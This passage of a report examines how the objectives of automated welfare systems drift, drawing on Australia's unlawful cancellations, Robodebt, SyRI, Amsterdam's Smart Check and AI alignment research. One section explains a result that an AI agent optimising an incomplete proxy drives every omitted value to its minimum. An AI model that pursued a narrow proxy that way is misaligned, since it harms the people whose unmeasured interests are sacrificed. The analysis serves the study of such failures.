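The follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people before DEWR paused them on 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. By December 2025 the agencies had repaid about A$873,000 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,450 each. Under its policy, DEWR would compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officers had used their discretion lawfully. DEWR recommended compensation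 in 651 cases, which suggests that lawful use of discretion would have changed the outcome in about two thirds of cases.

DEWR had meant the amendment to support existing practice, so the department changed nothing. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would change. DEWR replied that it intended to keep policies and processes as they were, and the Ombudsman found no record of further questions. The software therefore did not meet the requirement Parliament enacted, although it still worked as DEWR intended.

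DEWR tested the software against the department's business rules before each release, but the Ombudsman could not establish that it also tested the software against the law. Services Australia checked whether individual decisions had a basis in legislation, but it too assumed that the automated step was lawful. Monitoring the number of cancellations would probably not have helped, because the change in the law caused no jump in the figures. A test based on the amended law could have found the problem. Testers would have entered the details of a person who had no excuse but for whom cancellation was inappropriate, then checked whether the officer could let the payment continue.

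Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations almost four months later. In 2025 it accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). It later accepted the recommendations in the second report that concerned DEWR.

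By the definitions used here, the Framework's declared aim changed in April 2022 but its objective did not, which created a gap between the two. An agency that looks only for changes in a system's behaviour would miss this kind of failure.

### When one part changes and the others do not

Nancy Leveson calls this pattern *asynchronous evolution*, a term she takes from Jacques Leplat for when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. One example in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software from Ariane 4 although it flew a different path. Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight.

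In Australia, the safeguards fell behind as well. The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, bias and accessibility. DEWR drafted one but postponed it to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions, and still had no framework in August 2025. Letters to recipients were out of date too. In February 2025, seven months after the pause in cancellations, Services Australia was still warning people by letter that their payment might be cancelled after the next failure.

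Software updates can also do harm, so updating quickly is not enough. DEWR fixed two errors that had kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, but the fixes created a third error that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the software in June 2025 and found harm from hidden design flaws and from the unexpected effects of successive changes. After each change, someone has to check every step from the law to the payment.

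### Robodebt was unlawful from the start

An earlier Australian scheme, Robodebt, had a different fault. It took people's annual income from tax records and, unless they supplied better evidence, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average exceeded the income they had reported while on benefits, the government claimed they owed money. Entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, so this was the same mistake as Michigan's "income-spreading".

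The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) that when Robodebt began, the calculation stayed the same but the information going into it changed. But the law did not change after the launch, and the method was already unlawful on the first day.

We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by imagining that the law and the facts were still as they stood at launch. Under the law of 2018, the Framework's automatic cancellations would be lawful again, though just as harsh. Robodebt's debts would still be unlawful, so updating Robodebt for every later change would not have removed the fault.

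### Incomplete contracts

The requirements formula assumes that somebody can write down everything they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield question this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), where they compare an AI system's objective to a contract.

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because people fail to foresee some situations and find others too much work to describe. They also leave out some things they care about because a court could not verify them, such as whether an employee was considerate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the people who write objectives for machines leave gaps for similar reasons.

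Employment contracts work despite their gaps because employees use law, custom and common sense to fill them. A caseworker told to penalise missed appointments would probably make an exception for a man who was at his wife's funeral, but software applies the rule as written. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that better drafting will not be enough, and that machines need some equivalent of the norms and institutions that complete human contracts.

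The Australian case shows that people do not automatically use their judgement to fill gaps. For more than two years, Services Australia's officers had legal authority to make exceptions but did not use it, partly because the software acted as soon as they recorded a failure. The comparison with contracts is also imperfect because claimants never negotiated the terms.

Some of these gaps would exist even if the world never changed. An agency would still find it too expensive to list every good reason for missing an appointment, and it could not measure consideration. Unforeseen situations, by contrast, usually appear only after the system has been running for a while.

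### What happens to whatever a target leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell consider someone who values L attributes of the world but gives an AI agent a proxy that counts only J of them (J < L). They assume that more of any attribute is better, that every attribute uses up limited resources, and that the agent keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

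Under these assumptions, if the agent settles on a final state s*, every attribute k that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value, bₖ:

s*ₖ = bₖ

As long as an attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

For example, suppose an agency has 100 staff hours a week to divide between checking overpayments, checking underpayments and explaining decisions to claimants. It values all three equally, and each extra hour on a task brings less benefit than the one before. The total value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each task. The manager's only target is for overpayment checks.

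| Stage | Overpayments | Underpayments | Explanations | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 40 hours unused | 20 | 20 | 20 | 13.42 |
| Unused hours go to the target | 60 | 20 | 20 | 16.69 |
| All hours go to the target | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Best possible division | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 17.32 |

The target works well at first because it puts idle hours to use. Evaluators at that point would recommend keeping it, and the agency would end up worse off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for some ways of valuing the attributes, the loss has no limit.

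They also show that the results can improve if the person in charge updates the proxy over time, or if the proxy takes the omitted attributes into account, for instance by holding them steady. Suppose the manager steps in when the division is 60, 20 and 20. She sets a new target that gives both kinds of check equal weight and keeps explanations at 20 hours. The staff move to 40, 40 and 20, and total value rises to 17.12. She then sets a target for underpayment checks and explanations while keeping overpayment checks at 40. The staff move to 40, 30 and 30, and total value rises to 17.28, almost the maximum.

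This works only if the manager can see all three attributes and acts before the damage is done. Michigan's agency learned how many of its fraud findings were wrong only when it later reviewed them. The manager's values also stay the same. Updating corrects for what she left out of the target, so the theorem would hold even if priorities and facts never changed. Time matters because the damage grows as the agent keeps optimising.

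Real agencies do not fit the theorem's assumptions perfectly. They rarely pursue a target to the limit, because laws, courts and staff constrain them. Improving one attribute can also improve another. Clear explanations might prevent overpayments, which would give an agency with an overpayment target a reason to provide them. The theorem therefore indicates the direction in which a narrow target tends to push an agency, but not how far the agency will move.

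### Goals that stay vague however much we know

In the example, the manager at least knows what she values. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that people building AI systems often face goals that no amount of information would make precise. The paper starts with the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time.

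The same puzzle arises if a benefit rule refers to "hardship". According to *epistemicism*, the word has an exact boundary, but we don't know where it is. More research could then help an agency find it. According to *ontic incomparabilism*, no exact boundary exists, so even someone who knew every fact could not find one. According to *semantic indeterminism*, the boundary depends on how a community uses the word, so a debt adviser and a finance ministry official could both use "hardship" correctly and still draw the line in different places.

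Dobbe and colleagues connect each view with a way of gathering feedback. Researchers who assume a right answer exists try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Those who think values can't be ranked on one scale defend people's right to refuse a system altogether. Those who think the problem lies in language tend to measure whether outcomes are fair across groups. Dobbe and colleagues think none of these is enough by itself. Learning from behaviour, for example, works badly when behaviour is hard to observe or observing it would mean surveillance.

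Dobbe and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a *hard choice*, in which two options matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang had individual decisions in mind, but a public system affects people with different interests and unequal power, so the choice becomes political. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to leave room for dissent, including objections that nobody anticipated.

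Legislatures often settle vague questions with an arbitrary line, such as the age of adulthood, and leave it in place for decades, so vagueness alone does not show that a specification should change over time. But if the line was chosen rather than discovered, people who live with the consequences can reasonably ask for it to be reconsidered, and more data cannot settle their objection.

| Argument | Does it apply in a world that never changes? | What time adds |
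|---|---|---|
| The proof of R fails | Not if the proof was sound at launch | New facts and new laws |
| Contracts are incomplete | Yes, for terms that are costly to write or impossible to verify | Situations that nobody foresaw |
| The proxy omits something | Yes | More damage as optimisation continues |
| The goal is vague or contested | Yes | Shifts in who has a say and what they accept |

An agency therefore needs to review a specification even when no law or dataset has changed. Otherwise, it may never examine the gaps that were there at launch.

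### The case for fixed rules

Claimants also have good reasons to want stable rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller lists eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law. One is to change the rules so often that people can't plan around them, which is a risk if a system adjusts its own criteria every month. Another is to let officials act differently from the published rules, as happened in the Australian cancellations.

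Equal treatment is the most obvious benefit of a fixed rule, since two people with the same circumstances should get the same answer in March and in April. Fixed rules also give notice, so someone deciding whether to accept extra shifts can work out how they will affect her benefit. If the agency makes a mistake, she can appeal more easily when everyone agrees on which rule applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's standards for good decisions include notice, clear reasons, access to review and clearly assigned responsibility. All of these are harder to provide if the criteria have changed several times since the decision.

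A fixed specification also protects against politicians quietly changing a system's purpose. If a minister can turn a support system into an enforcement system by having someone edit a setting, the opposition and the public may not find out for years. If the specification is written into statute, changing it takes a debate and a vote. Washington's legislature used statutes in this way to protect its programme for young people leaving foster care.

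Flexibility can be unfair even when everyone means well. The Ombudsman's staff observed interviews in which Services Australia assessed people in or near the Penalty Zone. In the cases they examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could argue their own case and how willing they were to tell a stranger personal details. The rigid practice was not neutral either, given how many of the people who lost their payments were First Nations people.

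These arguments support stable public rules and a visible procedure for changing them, but not leaving software unchanged after the law has changed. The Australian software stayed the same, yet claimants got little of the certainty that fixed rules are supposed to provide, because officers did not apply the law that claimants could have relied on.

### Adjustable weights, and who adjusts them

One proposal aims to make a system's priorities both explicit and easy to change. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in the position paper *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, recommend that developers borrow the *social welfare function* from economics. It scores a policy π by adding up how well each person does under it, with some people counting for more than others:

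welfare(π; w) = E[w(x) × u(x, y; π)]

Here x is what the system records about a person, y is the true outcome, and u is how much the person benefits under the policy. The weight w(x) determines how much that benefit counts, and E is the average over the population. Here w applies to people, unlike the weights in the earlier formula for selecting reviews, which applied to kinds of error.

Rosenfeld and Xu point out that ordinary accuracy is a special case of this formula in which everyone has a weight of 1. A developer who maximises accuracy assumes that everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction. This is a choice about whose interests count, though it may be a reasonable one.

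Suppose an agency has 900 claimants with savings and 100 without, and it has to choose between two models.

| Model | Correct, with savings | Correct, without savings | Total correct | Weighted total if people without savings count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 915 | 975 |
| B | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 900 | 990 |

Model A is more accurate overall. Model B does better if people without savings count double, which an official might justify by pointing out that a mistaken suspension hurts them more. The models tie if people without savings count 1.5 times as much as others.

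The advantage is that everyone can see the weight and argue about it. Rosenfeld and Xu also think the approach gives policymakers more options than fairness constraints, which let them decide only what to make equal. It also accounts for how people respond. In their example, a school offers extra help to students whom a model selects, but some don't take part, so an accurate selection does less good than expected. A benefit agency could have the same problem with people who ignore a letter offering them money.

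Rosenfeld and Xu leave the choice of weights to a "social planner", who may be a real or an imaginary representative of society's preferences. A welfare agency has several real candidates for this role. Parliament has the best democratic claim but is unlikely to debate whether a weight should be 1.4 or 1.6. A minister could decide faster, with less scrutiny. If neither decides, the data scientists or the supplier will do so by default, and they may leave every weight at 1.

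When the weight is chosen matters as much as who chooses it. If officials choose it after seeing how both models perform, they can pick 1.4 to justify A or 1.6 to justify B. If they choose it once, before launch, it can become outdated like any other part of a specification. If they revise it every year, claimants lose some of the stability that fixed rules offer, and a new government can redirect the system by changing one number. Publishing each change with its date, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible would reduce that risk. Reward Reports, a format for documenting what a system optimises, or a legal duty to reassess modified systems could help to enforce this.

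The agency also needs the right data. It can't give more weight to disabled claimants if it doesn't record who is disabled, and missing data already limited DWP's fairness checks on its advances model. The weights don't solve the problems of incomplete contracts, omitted attributes or vague goals either, because someone still has to decide what goes into u, and anything they leave out has no weight.

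Some requirements do not fit into a weighted average. The 2022 Australian law entitled each person to have an official consider their circumstances before cancelling their payment. Under a welfare function, a large enough gain for others could justify skipping that step for those 964 people, however large their weights. A parliament that wants everyone to have such a right has to impose it as a constraint on the system, separately from the weights.

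## Methods for revising objectives during operation

A constraint rules out an action, however large the gain. A passenger train, for example, cannot move while a door is open, even if it is running late. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) take this example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and argue that public agencies could design constraints for machine learning too. A benefit agency might program its software so that it cannot stop a payment until an official has recorded a reason.

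### Constraints in place of a single objective

An agency has to know what it wants to prevent before it can choose its constraints. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers applied to Rotterdam's model and the Dutch childcare allowance, is a four-step method for identifying both.

1. Analysts define the system and list the *losses* that the people concerned would not accept, such as an entitled person going without money. They then name the *hazards*, the states of the system that can lead to a loss, and turn each into a constraint. If the hazard is that a payment stops although the claimant never got the agency's letter, the constraint is that no payment may stop before the agency has reached her.
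2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who instructs whom and what each learns in return. Instructions run from the minister through the board and managers to caseworkers and the payment software. Complaints and appeal results should travel back up.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*, which create a hazard when someone takes them, fails to take them or takes them at the wrong time. A caseworker who records "no reply" to a letter that went to an old address has taken one.
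4. They write *loss scenarios* that explain how this could happen. Perhaps another agency's address data arrive a month late, and managers count closed cases, so the caseworker has little reason to check.

Segeren and colleagues applied these steps to the Dutch agencies UWV and SVB and listed six losses:

- a citizen uses benefits unjustly, whether on purpose or by accident
- a citizen does not use benefits they are entitled to
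- the agency assesses a benefit incorrectly
- a citizen undergoes an unjust or disproportionate investigation or measure
- a citizen does not get efficient help
- a citizen cannot exercise their rights

This list includes both unjust use and non-use, so an agency that adopted it would have to check the other five losses before calling a drop in overpayments a success. Rotterdam's label covered only the first loss and part of the third.

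The list does not yet constrain anything. Segeren and colleagues left specific constraints out of their study and report that constraints were difficult to write, because of the kind of system and the breadth of their analysis. A constraint on train doors can rely on a sensor to detect whether a door is open, but people disagree about when an investigation becomes disproportionate. An agency can more easily write narrow constraints, such as a maximum number of reviews per person per year, although somebody still has to choose the number.

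Segeren and colleagues name three hazards: flawed logic in the algorithms, flawed information in them, and citizens who misunderstand the algorithms' role. The first two can lead to wrong amounts and unjust investigations, but Segeren and colleagues link non-use of benefits only to the third. A model that never checks for unclaimed entitlement is surely another cause of non-use.

STPA is unusually well suited to changes in political priorities because Segeren and colleagues count politicians' laws and policies among the control actions that can be unsafe. If a minister raises a savings target, analysts can return to the third step and ask what managers and caseworkers will do differently. But STPA doesn't give anyone the authority to decide which losses count. An agency would need its board or minister to adopt the list of losses before staff could rely on it.

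### What public professionals notice

Delfos and colleagues interviewed twelve people at ten Dutch public organisations. Some built or managed machine-learning systems, and others supervised them. The researchers asked in general terms about risks and remedies, then compared the answers with system safety theory.

Interviewees at several organisations said that values change over time and that this affects how designers settle trade-offs. More complex models can be more accurate but harder to explain, and nobody has set a standard for what counts as accurate enough or explainable enough. Openness about how a fraud-detection model works can help people evade it. An agency that protects privacy by not recording gender cannot test whether its model discriminates against women.

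Delfos and colleagues found four subjects missing or underdeveloped in the interviews. No interviewee called for explicit safety goals and constraints. The interviewees knew that organisations and politics affect safety, but this knowledge had not reached the design process. They wanted clear responsibilities but did not describe a full control structure. They did not mention that systems tend to "migrate" towards higher risk as pressure to save money builds and people, after a period without failures, forget why a safeguard exists.

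The last omission matters most here because migration, the tendency for safeguards to wear away, is close to what this report calls objective drift. The interviewees had seen values change but did not describe this tendency. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this omission is, and the interviewees were not experts in system safety. Some might have said a lot about constraints if asked directly.

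To catch migration, Delfos and colleagues recommend feedback that shows when a system's behaviour departs from its design, followed by a review of the constraints. Whoever acts on that feedback must know the goal and the constraints, be able to change the system, understand how it works, and see what state it is in. Some interviewees regarded citizens as one of the checks on government algorithms. Delfos and colleagues consider this unrealistic at present because citizens cannot see the risks, do not understand the systems and have few means of intervening.

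Paperwork alone will not meet the conditions either. One interviewee from a supervisory agency said that checklists make people stop thinking, and an agency could fill in an STPA form just as mechanically.

### Documentation that changes with the system

A written record can at least help with the first condition, knowing the current goal. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that an agency updates whenever it changes what a system optimises. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward, but the format also suits ordinary models that developers retrain periodically.

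A Reward Report has six sections: basic details of the system, what it is meant to optimise, its relations with institutions and the people it affects, its technical implementation, its evaluation, and its maintenance. The second section separates *performance metrics*, which the system or its designers try to improve, from *oversight metrics*, which people monitor but the system does not optimise. For a benefit model, the number of overpayments found might be a performance metric, and the number of people under review who were paid correctly might be an oversight metric. The designers have to explain why they left the oversight metrics out of the objective.

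The maintenance section sets a date for the next revision and lists events that should bring it forward, such as a metric crossing a safety limit or an audit demanded by a group entitled to one. It also contains a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other machine learning documentation. Here is an invented entry for the agency with 10,000 claims whose threshold depended on two values.

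| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | From 1 March, claims go to review at a score of 0.10 instead of 0.20 |
| Reason | The ministry raised the savings target. The agency now values catching an overpayment at nine times the harm of an unnecessary review, up from four times |
| Approver | The director of benefit checks, by name |
| People affected | 2,000 more people under review, of whom about 1,700 receive the correct amount |
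| Expected gain | About 300 more overpayments found |
| Trigger for an early review | Fewer than 10 in every 100 additional reviews find an overpayment |
| Review date | 1 September |

With this entry, a member of parliament or a claimants' group could argue about the nine-to-one ratio, which would otherwise stay hidden in a setting. The ratio also determines the trigger, because the extra reviews are not worthwhile, even by the agency's new values, if fewer than one in ten finds an overpayment.

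The entry records a forecast, and someone has to add the results later. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) acknowledge that Reward Reports fall short of tracking a system's performance on key metrics over time, although Gilbert was the lead author of the original proposal. They suggest continuously collecting comments from users and sorting them by standard measures, much as researchers already compare language models on accuracy, fairness and other qualities. Benefit agencies would have to invent such measures. They would also hear too little from claimants who are afraid to complain or don't know that a model selected them.

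Mehta and colleagues also examine American environmental impact statements, which a 1970 law introduced for major public projects. Agencies had to answer every public comment, which made their decisions more open. But officials assessed impacts piecemeal, and the statements often justified projects without holding anyone accountable for them. The number of comments also grew, reaching about 59,000 for one project in 2020. A changelog could likewise justify changes without holding anyone accountable if the director wrote each "reason" after making the decision and no one had the power to object.

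Drift would not appear in the changelog, because the changelog records decisions and drift happens without one. Triggers based on oversight metrics are the part of the format most likely to detect it, provided that staff keep measuring those metrics after launch.

Nobody has yet shown that the format works for benefit systems. Gilbert and colleagues give examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control system. They expect the format to be most useful where a system's actions have clear and automatic results, but the result of a benefit review depends heavily on the caseworker.

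### Letting software revise its own requirements

Some researchers want software to do part of the revising. Davide Dell'Anna's 2021 framework for revising requirements at run time adds a supervising program to the system. The program records whether participants comply with each requirement and whether the system achieves its overall objectives. It uses these records to estimate how compliance relates to success, then looks for a revised requirement that would make success more likely.

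Suppose an agency stops payments when claimants do not send evidence within 14 days. Its overall objective is that, three months later, entitled people are receiving their benefit and others are not. Of 1,000 claimants, 700 meet the deadline, and 630 of those (90%) end up with the right result. Of the 300 who miss it, only 120 (40%) do, mostly because the agency has stopped payments to people entitled to them. The total is 750 right results. If 900 people could meet a 28-day deadline and the two percentages stayed the same, the total would be 850, so the program would propose 28 days.

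To do this, the agency needs data on who complied, under what circumstances, and whether the overall objective was met. The last is hard to determine because the agency has to find out whether the people it stopped paying were entitled to the money. The forecast also assumes that claimants who need four weeks resemble those who need two.

Even with perfect data, the program revises only how it pursues its objective. If the ministry redefined success as money saved in the current year, a shorter deadline would score better on the same records, because each missed deadline stops a payment. The program could not detect that the new objective conflicts with the law. People therefore still have to set the objective, and they should probably approve each revision too, since frequent changes would deprive claimants of the predictability of fixed rules.

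### Steering by measured welfare

A related proposal comes from control engineering, the study of machines that adjust themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. (This kind of control has nothing to do with checking and sanctioning claimants.) Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, want automated systems that share out scarce resources to pursue an explicit measure of social welfare and keep correcting themselves as results come in. The controller looks for the decisions u that minimise

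C(J₁(x), …, Jₙ(x))

Here x is the measured outcome of those decisions, Jᵢ measures how bad that outcome is for person i, and C combines these values into one number. Like the weights in the earlier welfare function, C contains a judgement about whose interests count.

Suppose an agency has 60 extra staff hours a week to divide between two offices, North and South, which have the same number of new claimants. Without these hours, claimants would wait 60 days in North and 50 in South. Each extra hour shortens the wait by 0.6 days in North and 0.4 days in South.

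| Rule | Hours, North | Hours, South | Wait, North | Wait, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 30 | 30 | 42 days | 38 days |
| Help whoever waits longest | 34 | 26 | 39.6 days | 39.6 days |
| Minimise the total wait | 60 | 0 | 24 days | 50 days |

Hall and colleagues use social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual interests into a collective ranking, to determine when each rule is justified. The agency can justify minimising the total only if it can claim that a day's delay harms a claimant in South as much as one in North. To justify helping whoever is worst off, it only has to know who that is. If it can make neither comparison, it can still measure how much each person gains relative to a common fallback, such as getting no service, and maximise the product of those gains.

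They also warn against having a controller minimise the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. The index is positive when two people bear costs of 1 and 2 but zero when both bear costs of 3, so the controller would choose the second outcome, even though it is worse for both people.

The period over which the agency adds up the burden on claimants also matters. In an example adapted from Hall and colleagues, a yearly check puts either 10 points of burden on one of two claimants or 8 points on each. In any single year, sharing the burden is better for the worse-off claimant. Over two years, taking turns is better, because each claimant bears 10 points instead of 16. A system that starts afresh every year would not account for this, or for the repeated investigations that happened in Rotterdam.

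With feedback, the agency does not have to predict every disturbance. If a factory closes and the wait in South rises by 20 days, a controller that favors the office with the longer wait will move hours to South until both offices have a wait of 51.6 days. The controller requires data on the current waits and the effect of an hour's work, but not on the factory closure.

Hall and colleagues' guarantee for this kind of controller covers only the state in which the system finally settles. If the agency moves two hours a week, the adjustment takes ten weeks, during which claimants in South wait longer. The controller does not compensate them afterwards. The method also assumes that outcomes respond quickly to decisions while outside conditions change slowly. Benefit checks fit these assumptions poorly. HMRC's early Child Benefit results, for instance, swung widely because different cases closed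 at different times, and a controller that reacted to them would mostly have been responding to the order in which cases closed.

An agency would therefore have to measure each person's outcome, how much it burdens them, and how it changes with the agency's decisions, and defend its comparisons between people. It could come close to doing this for waiting times, but not for the worry that a fraud enquiry causes or the loss to somebody who never applied. Hall and colleagues' examples are electricity, data networks and buses, where much more of the outcome is measurable.

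### Amsterdam's Smart Check

None of these methods lets claimants decide how objectives are revised. In a project that Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review investigated in 2025, Amsterdam tried to involve claimants and to test a model on a limited scale before relying on it.

The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace a caseworker's first review of welfare applications and choose which ones the city's investigators should examine. Officials hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them, which would save money and spare correctly paid people from being investigated. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a visible contribution from each characteristic. It used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, while Rotterdam's model used 315. The city left out gender, nationality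 and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

Despite these precautions, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others in early tests. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less, which reduced the difference between the groups.

The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project anyway. Its members objected to treating applicants as potential suspects, and reweighting could not resolve that objection. A model with equal error rates for every group would still have flagged people for investigation. The developers were making the existing objective fairer, but the council wanted a different one. The council could advise the city but not stop the project.

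In 2023 the city tried the model on roughly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Reweighting had corrected the errors in old cases, but the new applicants may have been different. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, and caseworkers continued to screen applications themselves.

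The pilot worked well as a test of the model. Officials compared the model with existing practice, looked at several groups, and stopped before the whole city depended on it. They also let journalists examine versions of it. But the pilot tested only whether Smart Check was a fair and effective way to choose whom to investigate. Good results would have given the city a reason to continue without weakening the council's objection. The city could have given the council's view more effect by asking the council to help choose the target variable, or by requiring its consent before the pilot began.

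Stopping the model left the city with the errors its caseworkers already made. It did not remove bias from welfare screening, because caseworkers can be biased too and are harder to test than a model.

### The SyRI judgment

Courts can stop a system, which an advisory council cannot do. Dutch public bodies used *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) to combine their data and look for signs of fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a foundation replaced people's names with codes, compared the combined data with a risk model, restored the identities in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the ministry for further examination. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, and Parliament had passed it without a debate, despite criticism from the data protection authority and the Council of State.

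In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate purpose and that using new technology for it makes sense. But the state had kept the risk model, its indicators and the method of analysis secret, even from the court. The law also let officials use almost any kind of personal data, and the judges found too few safeguards for two principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. *Purpose limitation* requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. *Data minimisation* limits the data to what those purposes require.

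The judges saw no sign that officials were using deep learning (an advanced kind of machine learning) or building risk profiles of people, but noted that the legislation allowed for both. SyRI could therefore have changed a great deal without anyone returning to parliament.

van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius nonetheless consider the immediate effects limited. The ruling depends on the particulars of SyRI and says little about fraud detection in general. Rotterdam, for instance, kept using its own risk model for more than a year afterwards. The judgment's main value is as a warning to legislators that they have to justify and explain such systems.

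### Would a new threshold trigger a legal duty?

Under the GDPR, an agency that changes a running system to use personal data for a new purpose generally needs a specific legal basis, unless the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the two purposes are linked and how the new use would affect the people concerned. If the risk changes, the agency must also review its data protection impact assessment, which is required for high-risk uses of data.

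The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less clear whether this includes a model that only selects claims for review, but an agency would be unwise to assume that such a model is exempt. Four of the Act's concepts are relevant to changes after launch.

The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider, usually the developer, specifies in its instructions and technical documents. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for benefit systems. An agency that substantially modifies a system it bought becomes the system's provider and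 takes on the provider's duties. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life (*post-market monitoring*). Before using a high-risk system, public agencies must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and they must update that assessment when its details change.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start date of the high-risk rules for benefit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems already in use by then, the Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the systems' design first.

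No court has ruled on how the Act's rules apply to benefit systems, so the following is one interpretation of the two laws.

| Change | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A minister raises the savings target | No duty | No duty |
| The agency lowers its threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 | Probably a review of the impact assessment | Probably an updated rights assessment; a new conformity assessment only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
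| Developers retrain the model on schedule with new review results | Usually no new duty | No new conformity assessment if the provider planned for it |
| Developers retrain the model to predict underpayments | Probably a review of the impact assessment | Probably a new conformity assessment, unless the intended purpose already covers it |
| The agency uses a model for finding unclaimed benefits to select people for fraud checks | A compatibility test or a specific legal basis | A new conformity assessment, and the agency may become the provider |

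Both laws work best for the case in the last row, where a tool is openly given a different purpose. They work worst when a minister changes the pressure on an agency but leaves the software alone. The lower threshold falls in between. It puts far more correctly paid people under review, yet the agency may only have to update its own documents and needs no outside approval.

Whether a later change in objective is recognisable as a change depends largely on how broadly the provider words the intended purpose. A city that builds its own model writes that purpose itself. "Finding overpayments among current recipients" would make many later changes visible, while "supporting the lawful payment of benefits" would cover nearly everything. The GDPR's requirement of a specific purpose should discourage the broader wording, and the SyRI judgment shows that judges can take the requirement seriously.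 But someone first has to bring a case, and the SyRI case took six organisations.

The AI Act also generally excludes software that only applies rules written by people. A European agency using software like Australia's compliance software or Michigan's logic trees could therefore change whom it penalises without triggering any duty under the Act. Claimants would have to rely on data protection and ordinary administrative law.
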